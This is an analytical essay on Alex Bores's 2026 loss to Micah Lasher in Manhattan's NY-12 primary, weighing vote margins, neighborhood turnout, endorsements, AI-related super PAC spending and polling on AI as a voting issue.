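The best case that the money worked is that it may deter legislators in other states, even if the advertisements didn't beat Bores. Those legislators could see only that he wrote an AI law, a super PAC spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. Evidence that Lasher was always the favorite doesn't change that. A legislator thinking about a similar bill need only believe that such advertisements might lose them a few points in a close race, over a subject that may win few votes.

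In *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can't Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*, published in The New York Times, a former venture capital partner argued that Leading the Future had raised its money to intimidate politicians who engaged too aggressively with AI governance, rather than to make the case for its own policies. The former partner traced the method to the cryptocurrency industry's spending in 2024.

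In May 2026, Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) grouped the AI networks with crypto's and with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Some of the politicians and activists quoted there thought such spending damages the spender. Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, said AIPAC had "overplayed its hand" in Democratic primaries and would take a long time to rebuild its credibility. He may be right, but a lobby's loss of credibility does little for a candidate who has already lost.

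The winner, Lasher, sat in the Assembly with Bores and supported the same AI law, which is a good reason to doubt that Manhattan's voters rejected AI regulation. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about deterrence. Bores led the effort to pass the law and drew $8 million in attacks, while Lasher added his name and drew no such attention from the industry. A cautious legislator could conclude that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safe but writing one is dangerous, which is close to the message Kovacevich thought Leading the Future was sending. Since a bill needs someone to draft it and push it through, a group could do a lot of harm to AI legislation by frightening only the few people willing to do that work.

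The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores only after he entered a race for Congress. A state legislator who plans to stay in the legislature has less reason to expect a similar campaign, though those who write prominent laws may well be the ones hoping for higher office. Writing the RAISE Act also brought Bores some $20 million in outside support and a national reputation, neither of which Lasher got from co-sponsoring it.

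Press coverage also matters because most legislators outside New York would have learned about the race from news reports. Many of those reports said that Leading the Future had not clearly won, and a defeat described as a draw or a Pyrrhic victory is less frightening than one described as decisive. Legislators in Albany, however, may have read City & State, which described OpenAI as the winner.

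Some candidates said the threat did not worry them. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, released an AI platform that went further than Bernie Sanders's and said he was not afraid of retaliation from AI companies, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*. Such statements are weak evidence about everyone else, because politicians have more reason to publicize defying the industry than quietly dropping a bill. The bills that legislators introduced and passed after June are a better guide than their statements about the race.

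## What the vote count shows

Commentators drew large conclusions from a gap of about four percentage points. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) lists the votes for the top five candidates as of 11:50 p.m. on election night. The percentages in the table come from City & State.

| Candidate | Votes on election night | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 40,106 | 39% |
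| Alex Bores | 35,822 | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,036 | 11% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,266 | 7% |
| George Conway | 6,212 | 6% |

Laura Dunn, Chris Diep and Patrick Timmins shared the remaining 2 percent or so.

These are unofficial figures from an unfinished count. The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* gave the same totals for the top two with 87 percent of ballots counted and Lasher 4,284 votes ahead. If the remaining ballots split the same way, his lead would have grown to about 4,900, close to the 5,000 that The Information reported.

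In *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates*, Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin (2026) put turnout in the district at 19 percent, about 13 points below 2025, when the city held its mayoral primary. That rate is probably a share of all registered voters. If it were a share of registered Democrats, the count of about 102,500 votes would imply 540,000 registered Democrats in the district, a sixth of the city's total. Only Democrats could vote in the primary, so turnout among eligible voters was probably higher.

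### How few voters could have changed the result

A voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes. On the election-night figures, Bores would have led by two votes if 2,143 people had switched to him from Lasher, which is about 2 percent of those whose votes had been counted. With a final gap of 5,000 and roughly 118,000 ballots, he would have needed about 2,500 people to switch, which is still about 2 percent. Winning by turnout alone would have been harder because each new supporter closes the gap by only one vote, so he would have needed 4,285 new supporters on the election-night figures.

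With a gap this small, several factors could each have decided the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jerry Nadler's endorsement moved 3,000 people from Bores to Lasher, Michael Bloomberg's money moved 4,000, and Leading the Future's attacks moved 2,500. If Bores would have won had any one of the three been absent, then it is correct to say that the attacks beat him and also correct to say that Nadler's endorsement did.

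The same reasoning applies to anything that helped Bores. He might have lost by 15 points without the money spent on his side, so that money could have helped him a great deal even though he lost.

The attacks could therefore have decided the race while moving few votes. If they turned one voter in 48 from Bores to Lasher, they changed who goes to Congress, but the same advertising would not have defeated a candidate with a ten-point lead. To judge how much such a campaign would hurt them, legislators need an estimate of how many votes it moves, which the margin in Manhattan doesn't provide.

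### West Side against East Side

Bores represents the Upper East Side in the Assembly and Lasher the Upper West Side. West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) reported that West Side candidates had won the recent contests between the two sides. Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's longtime representative, when they ran against each other for Congress in 2022, and Brad Hoylman-Sigal beat Keith Powers for Manhattan borough president in 2025. Hank Sheinkopf, a political consultant, told the paper that the district's boundaries had favored Nadler from the start because they tilted toward the West Side, where Democrats vote more heavily. Bores objected that Nadler had carried both sides of Central Park in his race and that voters were tired of being told to vote by geography.

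The early vote gave Lasher reason for confidence. The day before the primary, Lange's *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races* reported 38,340 early ballots in the district. The Upper West Side had cast 39 percent of them and the Upper East Side 29 percent, although the two had been almost level in the 2025 mayoral primary. The median early voter was 63. Lange thought an older electorate with long ties to local institutions would favor Lasher.

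Some of the West Side's enthusiasm may have come from the race for the Assembly seat Lasher was giving up. The public defender Eli Northrup and the rabbi Stephanie Ruskay were fighting hard to succeed him. Partway through early voting, Gothamist's *Few voters casting early ballots in NYC primaries* reported that turnout within the congressional district was highest in that Assembly district. Northrup and Ruskay drew about 25,000 votes between them, though some of those voters live north of the congressional boundary. People who came out for the Assembly race would also have seen Lasher, their own assemblyman, on the ballot for Congress.

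The Upper West Side's turnout advantage over the Upper East Side was ten percent of the early vote, or 3,834 ballots. Even if every early voter on the Upper West Side had chosen Lasher and every one on the Upper East Side had chosen Bores, that difference would have been smaller than Lasher's election-night lead. If people who voted on June 23 were spread across the district in the same way, the West Side's advantage grows to about 10,000 ballots. That would account for the whole lead only if each man beat the other by about 42 points in his own neighborhood, which seems unlikely in a field of eight. Higher turnout on the West Side probably helped Lasher without fully explaining his lead. He may also have won the West Side by more than Bores won the East Side.

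Hong and colleagues found that Bores won most of Hell's Kitchen, on the West Side, although Lasher won the Assembly district that contains it. That district, the 67th, also includes part of the Upper West Side and cast more votes in this primary than any other Assembly district. Lange had identified Hell's Kitchen, Murray Hill, Kips Bay and Stuyvesant Town as the places where an upset would have to come from, because their residents are younger, more often rent and have weaker ties to local political institutions. The vote therefore split partly along Central Park and partly between long-settled neighborhoods and newer ones.

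Lange's forecast deserves some caution. He predicted that Lasher would win by eight points, twice the actual margin, and he expected Representative Adriano Espaillat to survive in the neighboring 13th district, where Espaillat lost. Bores did better than Lange expected from the early vote, either because Bores gained ground on election day or because Lange had overrated Lasher's advantage.

### Nadler, Hochul and the clubs

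Nadler had held the seat for 34 years when he endorsed Lasher, his former aide, on February 9, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul, whom Lasher had served as policy director, also endorsed him, as did Hoylman-Sigal and the city comptroller, Mark Levine. Maloney endorsed Bores, as did many of the city's labor unions and Assembly and City Council members from across the city.

Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, credited the result to the Upper West Side's political clubs, its co-op buildings where candidates meet residents in basement rooms, and at least 60 years of neighborhood organizing. She rejected the idea that technology money had decided the race. Walsh lives in the neighborhood and was pleased with the result, and much of her evidence comes from Lange's early-vote analysis. But her account fits the known returns better than one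 in which advertising alone decided the race, since advertisements reached voters in Hell's Kitchen as well as on Riverside Drive.

Some candidates with establishment support lost other primaries the same night. In the 7th district, Antonio Reynoso lost to Claire Valdez despite the backing of the retiring representative, Nydia Velázquez. Two sitting members of Congress, Espaillat and Dan Goldman, also lost. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had endorsed all three winners, but he stayed out of the 12th, so Lasher did not face the organization that beat the others. The 12th also had an unusually old electorate. Hong and colleagues found that turnout among its voters over 75 had fallen by less than five points since 2025, while turnout among people under 34 had dropped by more than half across the city's four most competitive congressional districts. Nadler's endorsement probably mattered more to people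 who had been voting for him since the 1990s.

The effect of Nadler's help is hard to separate from Lasher's home advantage. Nadler's strongest supporters live on the West Side, where Lasher would have been popular anyway, so either could explain a large Lasher vote on West End Avenue.

Hochul had an obvious reason to prefer a man who used to work for her, so her support may have had nothing to do with AI, even though she had insisted on weakening Bores's bill.

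### The split field

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Sheinkopf had predicted that several East Side candidates would divide the vote there and give Lasher an edge. Schlossberg grew up on the Upper East Side, and Diep lives there.

If another candidate had dropped out and all of that candidate's supporters had voted for either Lasher or Bores, Bores would have needed the share shown in the table to finish first. These are rough estimates based on election-night totals.

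| Candidate who drops out | Votes to be divided | Share Bores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Schlossberg | 11,036 | 69% |
| Schwalbe | 7,266 | 80% |
| Conway | 6,212 | 84% |
| All three | 24,514 | 59% |

To win, Bores would have needed a lopsided share of any one candidate's voters or a smaller majority of all three candidates' voters. Nobody has published evidence of these voters' second choices. Some would also have stayed home, which would have raised the share Bores needed among the rest.

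The geographic version of the argument is weaker than it looks, because if people vote for their neighbors, the minor candidates hurt Lasher as well as Bores. Schlossberg and Conway had both lived in Chelsea in recent years, and Schwalbe, Dunn and Timmins all came from the West Side and could have taken votes from Lasher.

### Israel and the candidates' records

The 12th is the most Jewish congressional district in the country, and Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) called the candidates' views on Israel a key focus of the campaign. A reader suggested in a letter in *Political Bytes, Local Edition* that the issue might have decided the race, because Schwalbe, who had called Israel's actions a genocide, received roughly 7,300 votes and Bores lost by about 4,300.

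The comparison leaves out the votes Lasher would have gained if Schwalbe had not run. Bores would have needed four in five of her supporters if the rest had voted for Lasher, or about 4,300 of them if the rest had stayed home. He also offered little to attract them on Israel. The letter said Bores wanted to stop supplying offensive weapons, but The Forward reported that neither he nor Lasher supported blocking weapons sales. Both called themselves pro-Israel and opposed to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and both supported a bill Lasher had introduced to restrict protests outside houses of worship. Some progressive groups critical of Israel did support Bores, so Schwalbe's voters may have preferred him, but the preference would have had to be strong to make up the difference.

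The two men agreed on much else. Ballotpedia quoted the journalist Ron Kampeas, who saw "broad agreement on making New York affordable and stopping Trump's excesses" across the field and thought candidates were using personal stories to stand out. Lasher emphasized his experience. Levine said on election night that voters had shown experience still mattered, and Richard Robbins, a supporter at Lasher's party, told Saltonstall and Seltz that he wanted someone who would be an effective representative for a long time. Bores had served longer in the Assembly, but Lasher had spent two decades working for powerful New Yorkers. The advantage this experience gave him is hard to separate from the advantage of their endorsements.

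The geography of the vote best supports the local explanation based on Lasher's Upper West Side base and the institutions behind it. The split field could have changed the result, but only if the other candidates' supporters strongly preferred Bores to Lasher. Policy differences are the least convincing explanation because there were so few.

### What the returns cannot reveal

The vote count does not show why people voted as they did, and no exit poll of the district appears to exist. The nearest substitute is a pre-election survey commissioned by AARP (2026), the lobby for older Americans. It covered 416 registered Democrats aged 50 or over in the district and ran from May 27 to June 1. Asked which issue mattered most to their vote in the primary, 49 percent chose threats to democracy, followed by prices and the cost of living (9 percent) and jobs and the economy (8 percent).

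The survey didn't offer AI as an answer, so it can't show how many people would have put AI first. Someone worried about AI might have picked jobs, or even threats to democracy. The survey does suggest that about half of older Democrats were most concerned with an issue on which every leading candidate agreed with them. They may have been choosing the candidate they thought would oppose Trump most effectively, which was how Lasher had presented himself. The survey also left out everyone under 50, the group in which Lange expected Bores to do best.

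The closest thing to evidence that AI won Bores votes comes from John Mollenkopf, a political scientist at the City University of New York. He described Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards to Hong and colleagues as "Google land," full of young technology workers who probably knew about Bores's background in the industry and the super PAC money around him. That is plausible for this part of the district, but election returns are counted by place and don't show whether the people in Hell's Kitchen who voted for Bores work in technology. Technology workers may also have liked having a computer scientist on the ballot without caring much about safety plans and incident reports. And a 30-year-old renter who had never heard of Nadler's clubs had less reason to vote for Nadler's choice than a retired professor on Riverside Drive did.

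Even knowing every voter's motives would not make the primary a referendum on AI rules, because Lasher and Bores had both backed the RAISE Act. Together they took 74 percent of the votes counted on election night, but that share does not measure support for AI regulation among Manhattan's Democrats, and the 65 percent who voted for candidates other than Bores did not necessarily oppose it.

Readers of the local news site West Side Rag, commenting on Saltonstall and Seltz's report, disagreed about whether the choice between Bores and Lasher mattered for AI rules. One regretted that primary voters did not understand or care about the danger from AI. Another answered that Lasher would be no different from Bores on regulation: "It was not a point of disagreement." A third asked why AI companies had then spent millions against Bores, and another reader replied that Bores was the one who had sponsored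 major legislation.

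## What the spending records show

Outside groups spent about $40 million on the Manhattan primary, roughly half of it in support of Alex Bores. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within 24 or 48 hours as an election approaches, so reporters could follow most of the spending as it happened. Super PACs disclose their donors less often, so voters could not learn who had paid for some of the June advertising until after the primary.

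### Who spent what

Seven groups account for almost all of the money.

| Group | Main source of money | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action | For Bores | $13.1 million or $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.5 million |
| DREAM NYC | An Anthropic employee and a few others | For Bores | About $1.8 million |
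| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and progressive groups | For Bores | At least $250,000 |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | Up to $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Latino political committees | Against Lasher | Over $3 million |

The Think Big figure comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tally of FEC filings up to December 1. Think Big opposed only Bores and supported 16 other candidates. It spent more than five times as much on Bores as on anyone else.

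Counts of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending differ by almost $2 million. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent a total of $21.3 million for and against Bores. Subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $15.03 million. Late or amended filings may explain the difference, or the tracker may count some expenses twice. By either count, the group spent far more to elect Bores than Think Big spent to defeat him.

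City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) gives the amounts for Larsen, Bloomberg and Nuestro PAC, which says it mobilizes Latino voters. Stand for New York PAC (2026) confirmed in an FEC report that it had received $10 million and had spent $8.7 million by June 3. Lasher therefore had most of Bloomberg's help before the heaviest spending on Bores began. Whitney Curry Wimbish of The American Prospect reported the Guardrails Alliance purchase, made after early voting had started.

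### Why the published totals differ

News reports put total spending on the race at anywhere from $21 million to more than $40 million. The totals differ mostly because they include different groups. The rest of the difference comes from the two counts for Jobs and Democracy PAC.

| Published total | Groups that fit it | Sum in millions |
|---|---|---|
| $21 million | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC, lower count | $21.3 |
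| $23 million | The same two, higher count | $23.2 |
| $27 million | Those two plus You Can Push Back, DREAM NYC and Guardrails Alliance, lower count | $26.9 |
| $29 million | The same five, higher count | $28.8 |
| Over $40 million | All seven groups | $39.9 to $41.8 |

Sledge's article directly supports the first row, and Rogelberg breaks the $27 million into $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The explanations for $23 million and $29 million are inferences from the arithmetic. The last row is based on the assumption that Stand for New York spent everything it raised.

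The $27 million includes money from Larsen's personal fortune and a teachers' union, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported paying for ads in the race. Rogelberg's description of it as money from two AI companies is therefore too simple. Gizmodo's figure of over $40 million, published on primary day, is the best measure of all outside spending. Gizmodo also cited the tracking firm AdImpact, which counted more than $26 million in ad spending and ranked the race second among recent House primaries.

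On the day of the vote, Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had spent $21 million supporting Bores through five "dark-money super PACs." Unlike Sledge's $21 million figure, this one leaves out Leading the Future's own spending. The four groups that supported Bores spent between $18.7 million and $20.6 million. Leading the Future may have counted Nuestro PAC as the fifth because it attacked Lasher, but that is a guess.

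The $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores is a better measure of the danger to a legislator than the larger totals, which also include Bloomberg's support for a former aide and money spent to help Bores.

### Where the money came from

Think Big's funding is fairly easy to trace. Of the $25 million it had raised by mid-October, $24.5 million came from Leading the Future, which names its own donors, and $500,000 came from the investor Ron Conway.

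It is harder to find out who produced the ads. In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that works on election law, accused Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, of unlawfully concealing who ultimately received their money. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from February lists Lantern Production Consultants, a company in Sparks, Nevada, as the recipient of its payments for digital ads, and a June filing lists the same company for television ads. The complaint concerns where the money went, so it casts no doubt on who supplied it.

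Jobs and Democracy PAC's money is much harder to trace. By the end of September it had raised $20.7 million, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. As a result, nobody outside the nonprofit can say who paid for most of the advertising that supported Bores.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is the only large donation to Public First Action on the public record. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the nonprofit not use it to "influence federal elections." If the nonprofit kept to that condition, the whole $15.4 million came from other donors, none of them named. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing more by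 the end of June. That would leave about $60 million from others, enough to cover the $15.4 million. But the $80 million is the nonprofit's own figure, and outsiders cannot check how it used each donation.

A smaller share of the money came from named donors, most of it from people who work at Anthropic. A super PAC called Public First gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists eight donors who gave it a total of $3.4 million in the same three months. Six of them worked for Anthropic and supplied 93 percent of that total, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. About $2.4 million arrived between June 8 and June 11, roughly two weeks before the vote.

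DREAM NYC had a similar donor base. Transformer lists its three main donors up to the end of March, by which time Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic had given $290,000 of the $402,510 the group had raised. Including a direct gift to Jobs and Democracy PAC from the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, Anthropic's staff gave at least $3.5 million to groups that backed Bores or funded his backers. The records therefore show that people at Anthropic helped pay for the campaign, but not that the company did.

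AI company employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign, though federal law limits each person to small amounts. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 contributions from Anthropic staff, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI staff, worth $57,500. The OpenAI employees gave even though their company's president was helping to fund the attacks on Bores.

Leading the Future's complaint about dark money is fair of Jobs and Democracy PAC. Transformer made the same criticism, noting that a group campaigning for more transparency from AI companies was keeping its own donors secret. The complaint does not fit You Can Push Back, whose only donor was Larsen. Transformer also reported that a government accountability group considered the ties between DREAM NYC and Bores's campaign close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

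Nuestro PAC's role is the least clear. On June 8, it reported $1.75 million of television and digital ads against Lasher (Nuestro PAC, 2026). No leading candidate in the race was Latino. Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) noted that voters would not learn who had funded the ads until after the election. City & State found that Somos PAC, a recent donor to Nuestro PAC, had received a large donation from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. City & State suggested that the ads might be part of the fight over AI.

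A case in Colorado gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which then advertised for a House candidate without voters knowing about the gift. But nobody has shown that Public First or any AI company paid for the ads against Lasher.

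### What the ads were about

Leading the Future first attacked Bores over AI policy, with the early ad about a "patchwork" of state rules. By January, Think Big had moved on to his years at Palantir. City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC accused him of hypocrisy over his work there, and that his campaign answered that the software was for a Justice Department contract to read big banks' loan records and had nothing to do with ICE.

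The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big. City & State called this a technical distinction that might do little to soften the charge of hypocrisy against the super PAC itself.

By June the ads had little to do with how to regulate AI. Fortune (2026) described a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five ads were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, which supported Bores, a robotic voice introduced itself as a super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

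Other groups supporting Bores also focused on who was paying for the attacks. DREAM NYC ran an ad about Think Big's donors, and Guardrails Alliance ran one saying that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were "spending millions to buy this congressional seat." Adam Green, a board member of the nonprofit linked to Guardrails Alliance, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the other side's volume of advertising "from an asset to a liability." He thought Anthropic was badly placed to make this argument because it was also an AI company.

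Nobody appears to have counted how many of the ads mentioned AI policy. Among the ads that reporters described in any detail, only the patchwork ad argued about how government should regulate AI. Several of Bores's supporters mentioned AI, but as the source of the money spent against him.

This makes the result a weaker test of public opinion on AI rules, but it may increase the threat to legislators, because Think Big could attack a legislator who wrote an AI law without defending the industry's position on it.

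### Did the attacks help Bores?

Encode AI's Nathan Calvin credited the attacks with lifting Bores from single digits to a close second. Public polls of the primary were scarce, so the claim can be checked only against a few rough estimates of his support. The table lists them with the money each side had spent by then.

| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Bores's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
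| November 17, 2025 | Campaign announced | Nothing yet | Single digits, according to Calvin |
| Mid-February 2026 | $1.2 million | First $450,000 from Jobs and Democracy PAC | No published poll |
| March and early April | At least $1.7 million | Under $2 million | The two networks' surveys disagree on whether he leads |
| May | Over $2.4 million | Rising | Narrowly ahead in two internal polls |
| June 4 | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | No clear reading |
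| June 23 | $8.2 million | $18.7 million to $20.6 million | Level with Lasher in late polls, then loses by four points |

The February figures come from Think Big's filing and from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The estimate of under $2 million is an upper limit. Around April 10, Transformer counted $3.6 million in nationwide spending by groups favoring stricter rules, and about $1.6 million of that had gone to a North Carolina primary. George Conway's campaign and a super PAC supporting Bores commissioned the two May polls, which also found many undecided voters.

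Bores's allies spent around $19 million in total, but they spent more than 70 percent of it after June 4, so that total cannot explain how he became a leading candidate by May. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, still shows a running total of only $3.9 million. Bores became competitive when the two sides' spending was much more even, which makes Calvin's account more plausible than it appears from the final totals.

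The records still don't show that the attacks caused the rise. National press coverage started when Leading the Future announced its campaign, before it had spent much on ads. Bores might also have gained support as any new candidate does. The best time to test the effect would have been from mid-November to mid-February, when little paid advertising countered the attacks. Regular independent polls from those three months could have shown whether his support jumped after the announcement, jumped after the first ads, or grew steadily. Without them, the baseline is Calvin's recollection that Bores was in single digits, and the next measurements are the two networks' conflicting surveys.

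The June spending is less encouraging for Bores's supporters. After June 4 they spent at least another $13 million, compared with about another $4 million from Think Big, and Nuestro PAC was attacking Lasher over the same weeks. Yet Bores, who had a narrow lead in two May polls from rivals or allies, lost by four points. The late attacks may have hurt him more than the supporting ads helped. Or he may never have led, since those polls are poor evidence of a lead, and undecided voters may have followed Nadler and the local clubs. The late polls were also imperfect. Gizmodo reported that they showed Jack Schlossberg not far behind the top two, but he finished with 11 percent.

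The effect of the supporting ads cannot be separated from the effects of the attacks and the press coverage, partly because all three increased together. Both sides spent the most in June, when press coverage also peaked, so a voter who saw one kind of message had probably seen the others. During the debate broadcast, viewers saw an attack and two replies within a few minutes.

The ads supporting Bores also depended on the attacks for their message. One used a robotic voice to impersonate a hostile super PAC, and it could not have run if no such group had opposed him. If that ad won votes for Bores, both the groups that paid to air it and Leading the Future, which gave them the material, contributed to the result.

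Some of the money also came in response to the attacks. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First network and told Transformer that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular." Larsen told The New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him and that he wanted to act as a counterweight, according to City & State. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that their donations had grown because of anger at spending against pro-regulation candidates.

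If attacks on Bores led donors to pay for ads that won him votes, then the attacks backfired, though indirectly. That would be of limited use to a state legislator in, say, Ohio. Donors rallied to Bores because he was the first target and was running for an open seat in the country's media capital, and they might not do the same for a tenth target.

A better test would compare similar voters who saw different mixes of ads, ideally because a campaign had assigned the ads at random. Campaigns and super PACs sometimes run such experiments privately, but neither network has published one for this race. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that $8 million in attacks destroyed Bores's candidacy, but not to determine whether he would have won more votes without them.

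### Spending per vote

The four groups that supported Bores spent between $520 and $575 for each of the 35,822 votes he had on election night. Bloomberg's $10 million comes to about $250 for each of Lasher's 40,106 votes. Counting the remaining ballots would lower these per-vote amounts by about an eighth.

These averages don't establish that Bores's supporters wasted their money. Most of his voters would presumably have backed him without the ads, so each vote the ads gained must have cost much more than $575. Lasher's lower figure doesn't mean that Bloomberg's advertising was better, because Lasher also had help from Nadler, the governor and the West Side clubs, which does not appear in super PAC filings.

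If Think Big's attacks had moved 2,143 voters from Bores to Lasher, just enough to decide the election-night count, each switched vote would have cost about $3,800. That would be a very inefficient way to persuade voters, even if it decided the race. But this calculation is not evidence that the attacks changed any votes, and the result would be the same even if they had gained Bores votes.

Leading the Future could also afford to repeat the campaign. Axios reported that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. That was enough for almost four more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left between them. Their parent nonprofit could presumably have given them more, but a legislator would have had to rely on the nonprofit's own account of how much.

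## What opinion surveys show about AI as a voting issue

Several of the June interpretations of Bores's defeat depend on how many people choose a candidate because of AI. Carson thought the Manhattan race had made AI safety a salient issue, while Kovacevich doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. In 2026 surveys, most Americans distrusted AI and wanted rules for it, but few named it as a main reason for their vote.

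### Holding an opinion and voting on it

People can want AI rules without giving the issue much weight when they vote. A legislator gains votes by writing an AI bill only among people who agree with it and would change their vote, or turn out, because of it.

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters nationally from May 29 to June 3, three weeks before the primary. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two top issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. Most of the 6 percent therefore did not think extinction likely and presumably had other worries, such as jobs.

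Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. Voters could similarly come to care more about AI quickly, though a legislator writing a bill now can't count on that.

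### Opinion before the primary

NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters by phone and text message from February 27 to March 3, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57 percent of those voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite.

NBC also asked people whether they felt positive or negative about a list of names. AI got 26 percent positive and 46 percent negative. The Democratic Party did slightly worse, with 30 percent positive and 52 percent negative, and Angelo (2026) made the comparison in the headline *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*. Yet in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that Democratic House candidates led by 8 points among registered voters by early October.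 People often vote for a party they dislike, so voters who dislike AI companies may still vote for a candidate those companies' investors support.

Americans' opinion of AI was also getting worse. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

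Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle it better. Fifty-one percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In a Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos poll the same month, cited by NOTUS, 51 percent trusted neither party. Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, so some of those respondents probably had little faith in either.

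### How wording changes the answers

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm led by the data analyst David Shor, published some of the year's most quoted results in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). In a January survey of 8,559 people, 57 percent thought AI was advancing too fast, 26 percent at the right pace and 2 percent too slowly.

The firm also asked about optimism in two ways. Asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole," 18 percent of respondents were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. Asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. An advocate could cite the first result to show that the public is gloomy about AI, and an industry group could cite the second to show that it is evenly split.

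Even mentioning AI may make people more worried. In a March survey, 52 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56 percent were concerned about losing one because of AI. The second number should not be higher, because the first question already covers jobs lost to AI.

Blue Rose's last slide compares how well videos on different subjects increase support for Democrats. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the whole presentation a Democratic messaging document. That is a good reason to be careful with questions that pair AI with billionaires or corporate profits. But NBC and Quinnipiac also found widespread distrust of AI, so that result did not come from Blue Rose's choice of questions.

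### AI's rank among other issues

Blue Rose's ranking of issues is the strongest evidence for Kovacevich's doubts. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, even though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Rogelberg put the sample at more than 6,000, while the firm's presentation combines several online surveys of between 2,716 and 8,559 people.

*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a version for the climate coalition America Is All In, gives the question as "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in that version. Blue Rose used a method called maxdiff, in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most important, and usually the least important too. Analysts combine the choices into a ranking. Because people have to choose, they can't call every issue important.

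Although AI ranked low, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* pointed out that it still came above guns, climate change and abortion. Those issues decide some people's votes even though the average person ranks them low, because a minority cares about them intensely. A similar minority could care intensely about AI, but the ranking can't show whether one does.

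Open-ended questions avoid suggesting AI to people who were not thinking about it. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in May to name the most important issue in their own words. AI was not among the top three answers for either party. Democrats most often mentioned the economy (33 percent), Iran and foreign policy (21 percent) and politics (14 percent).

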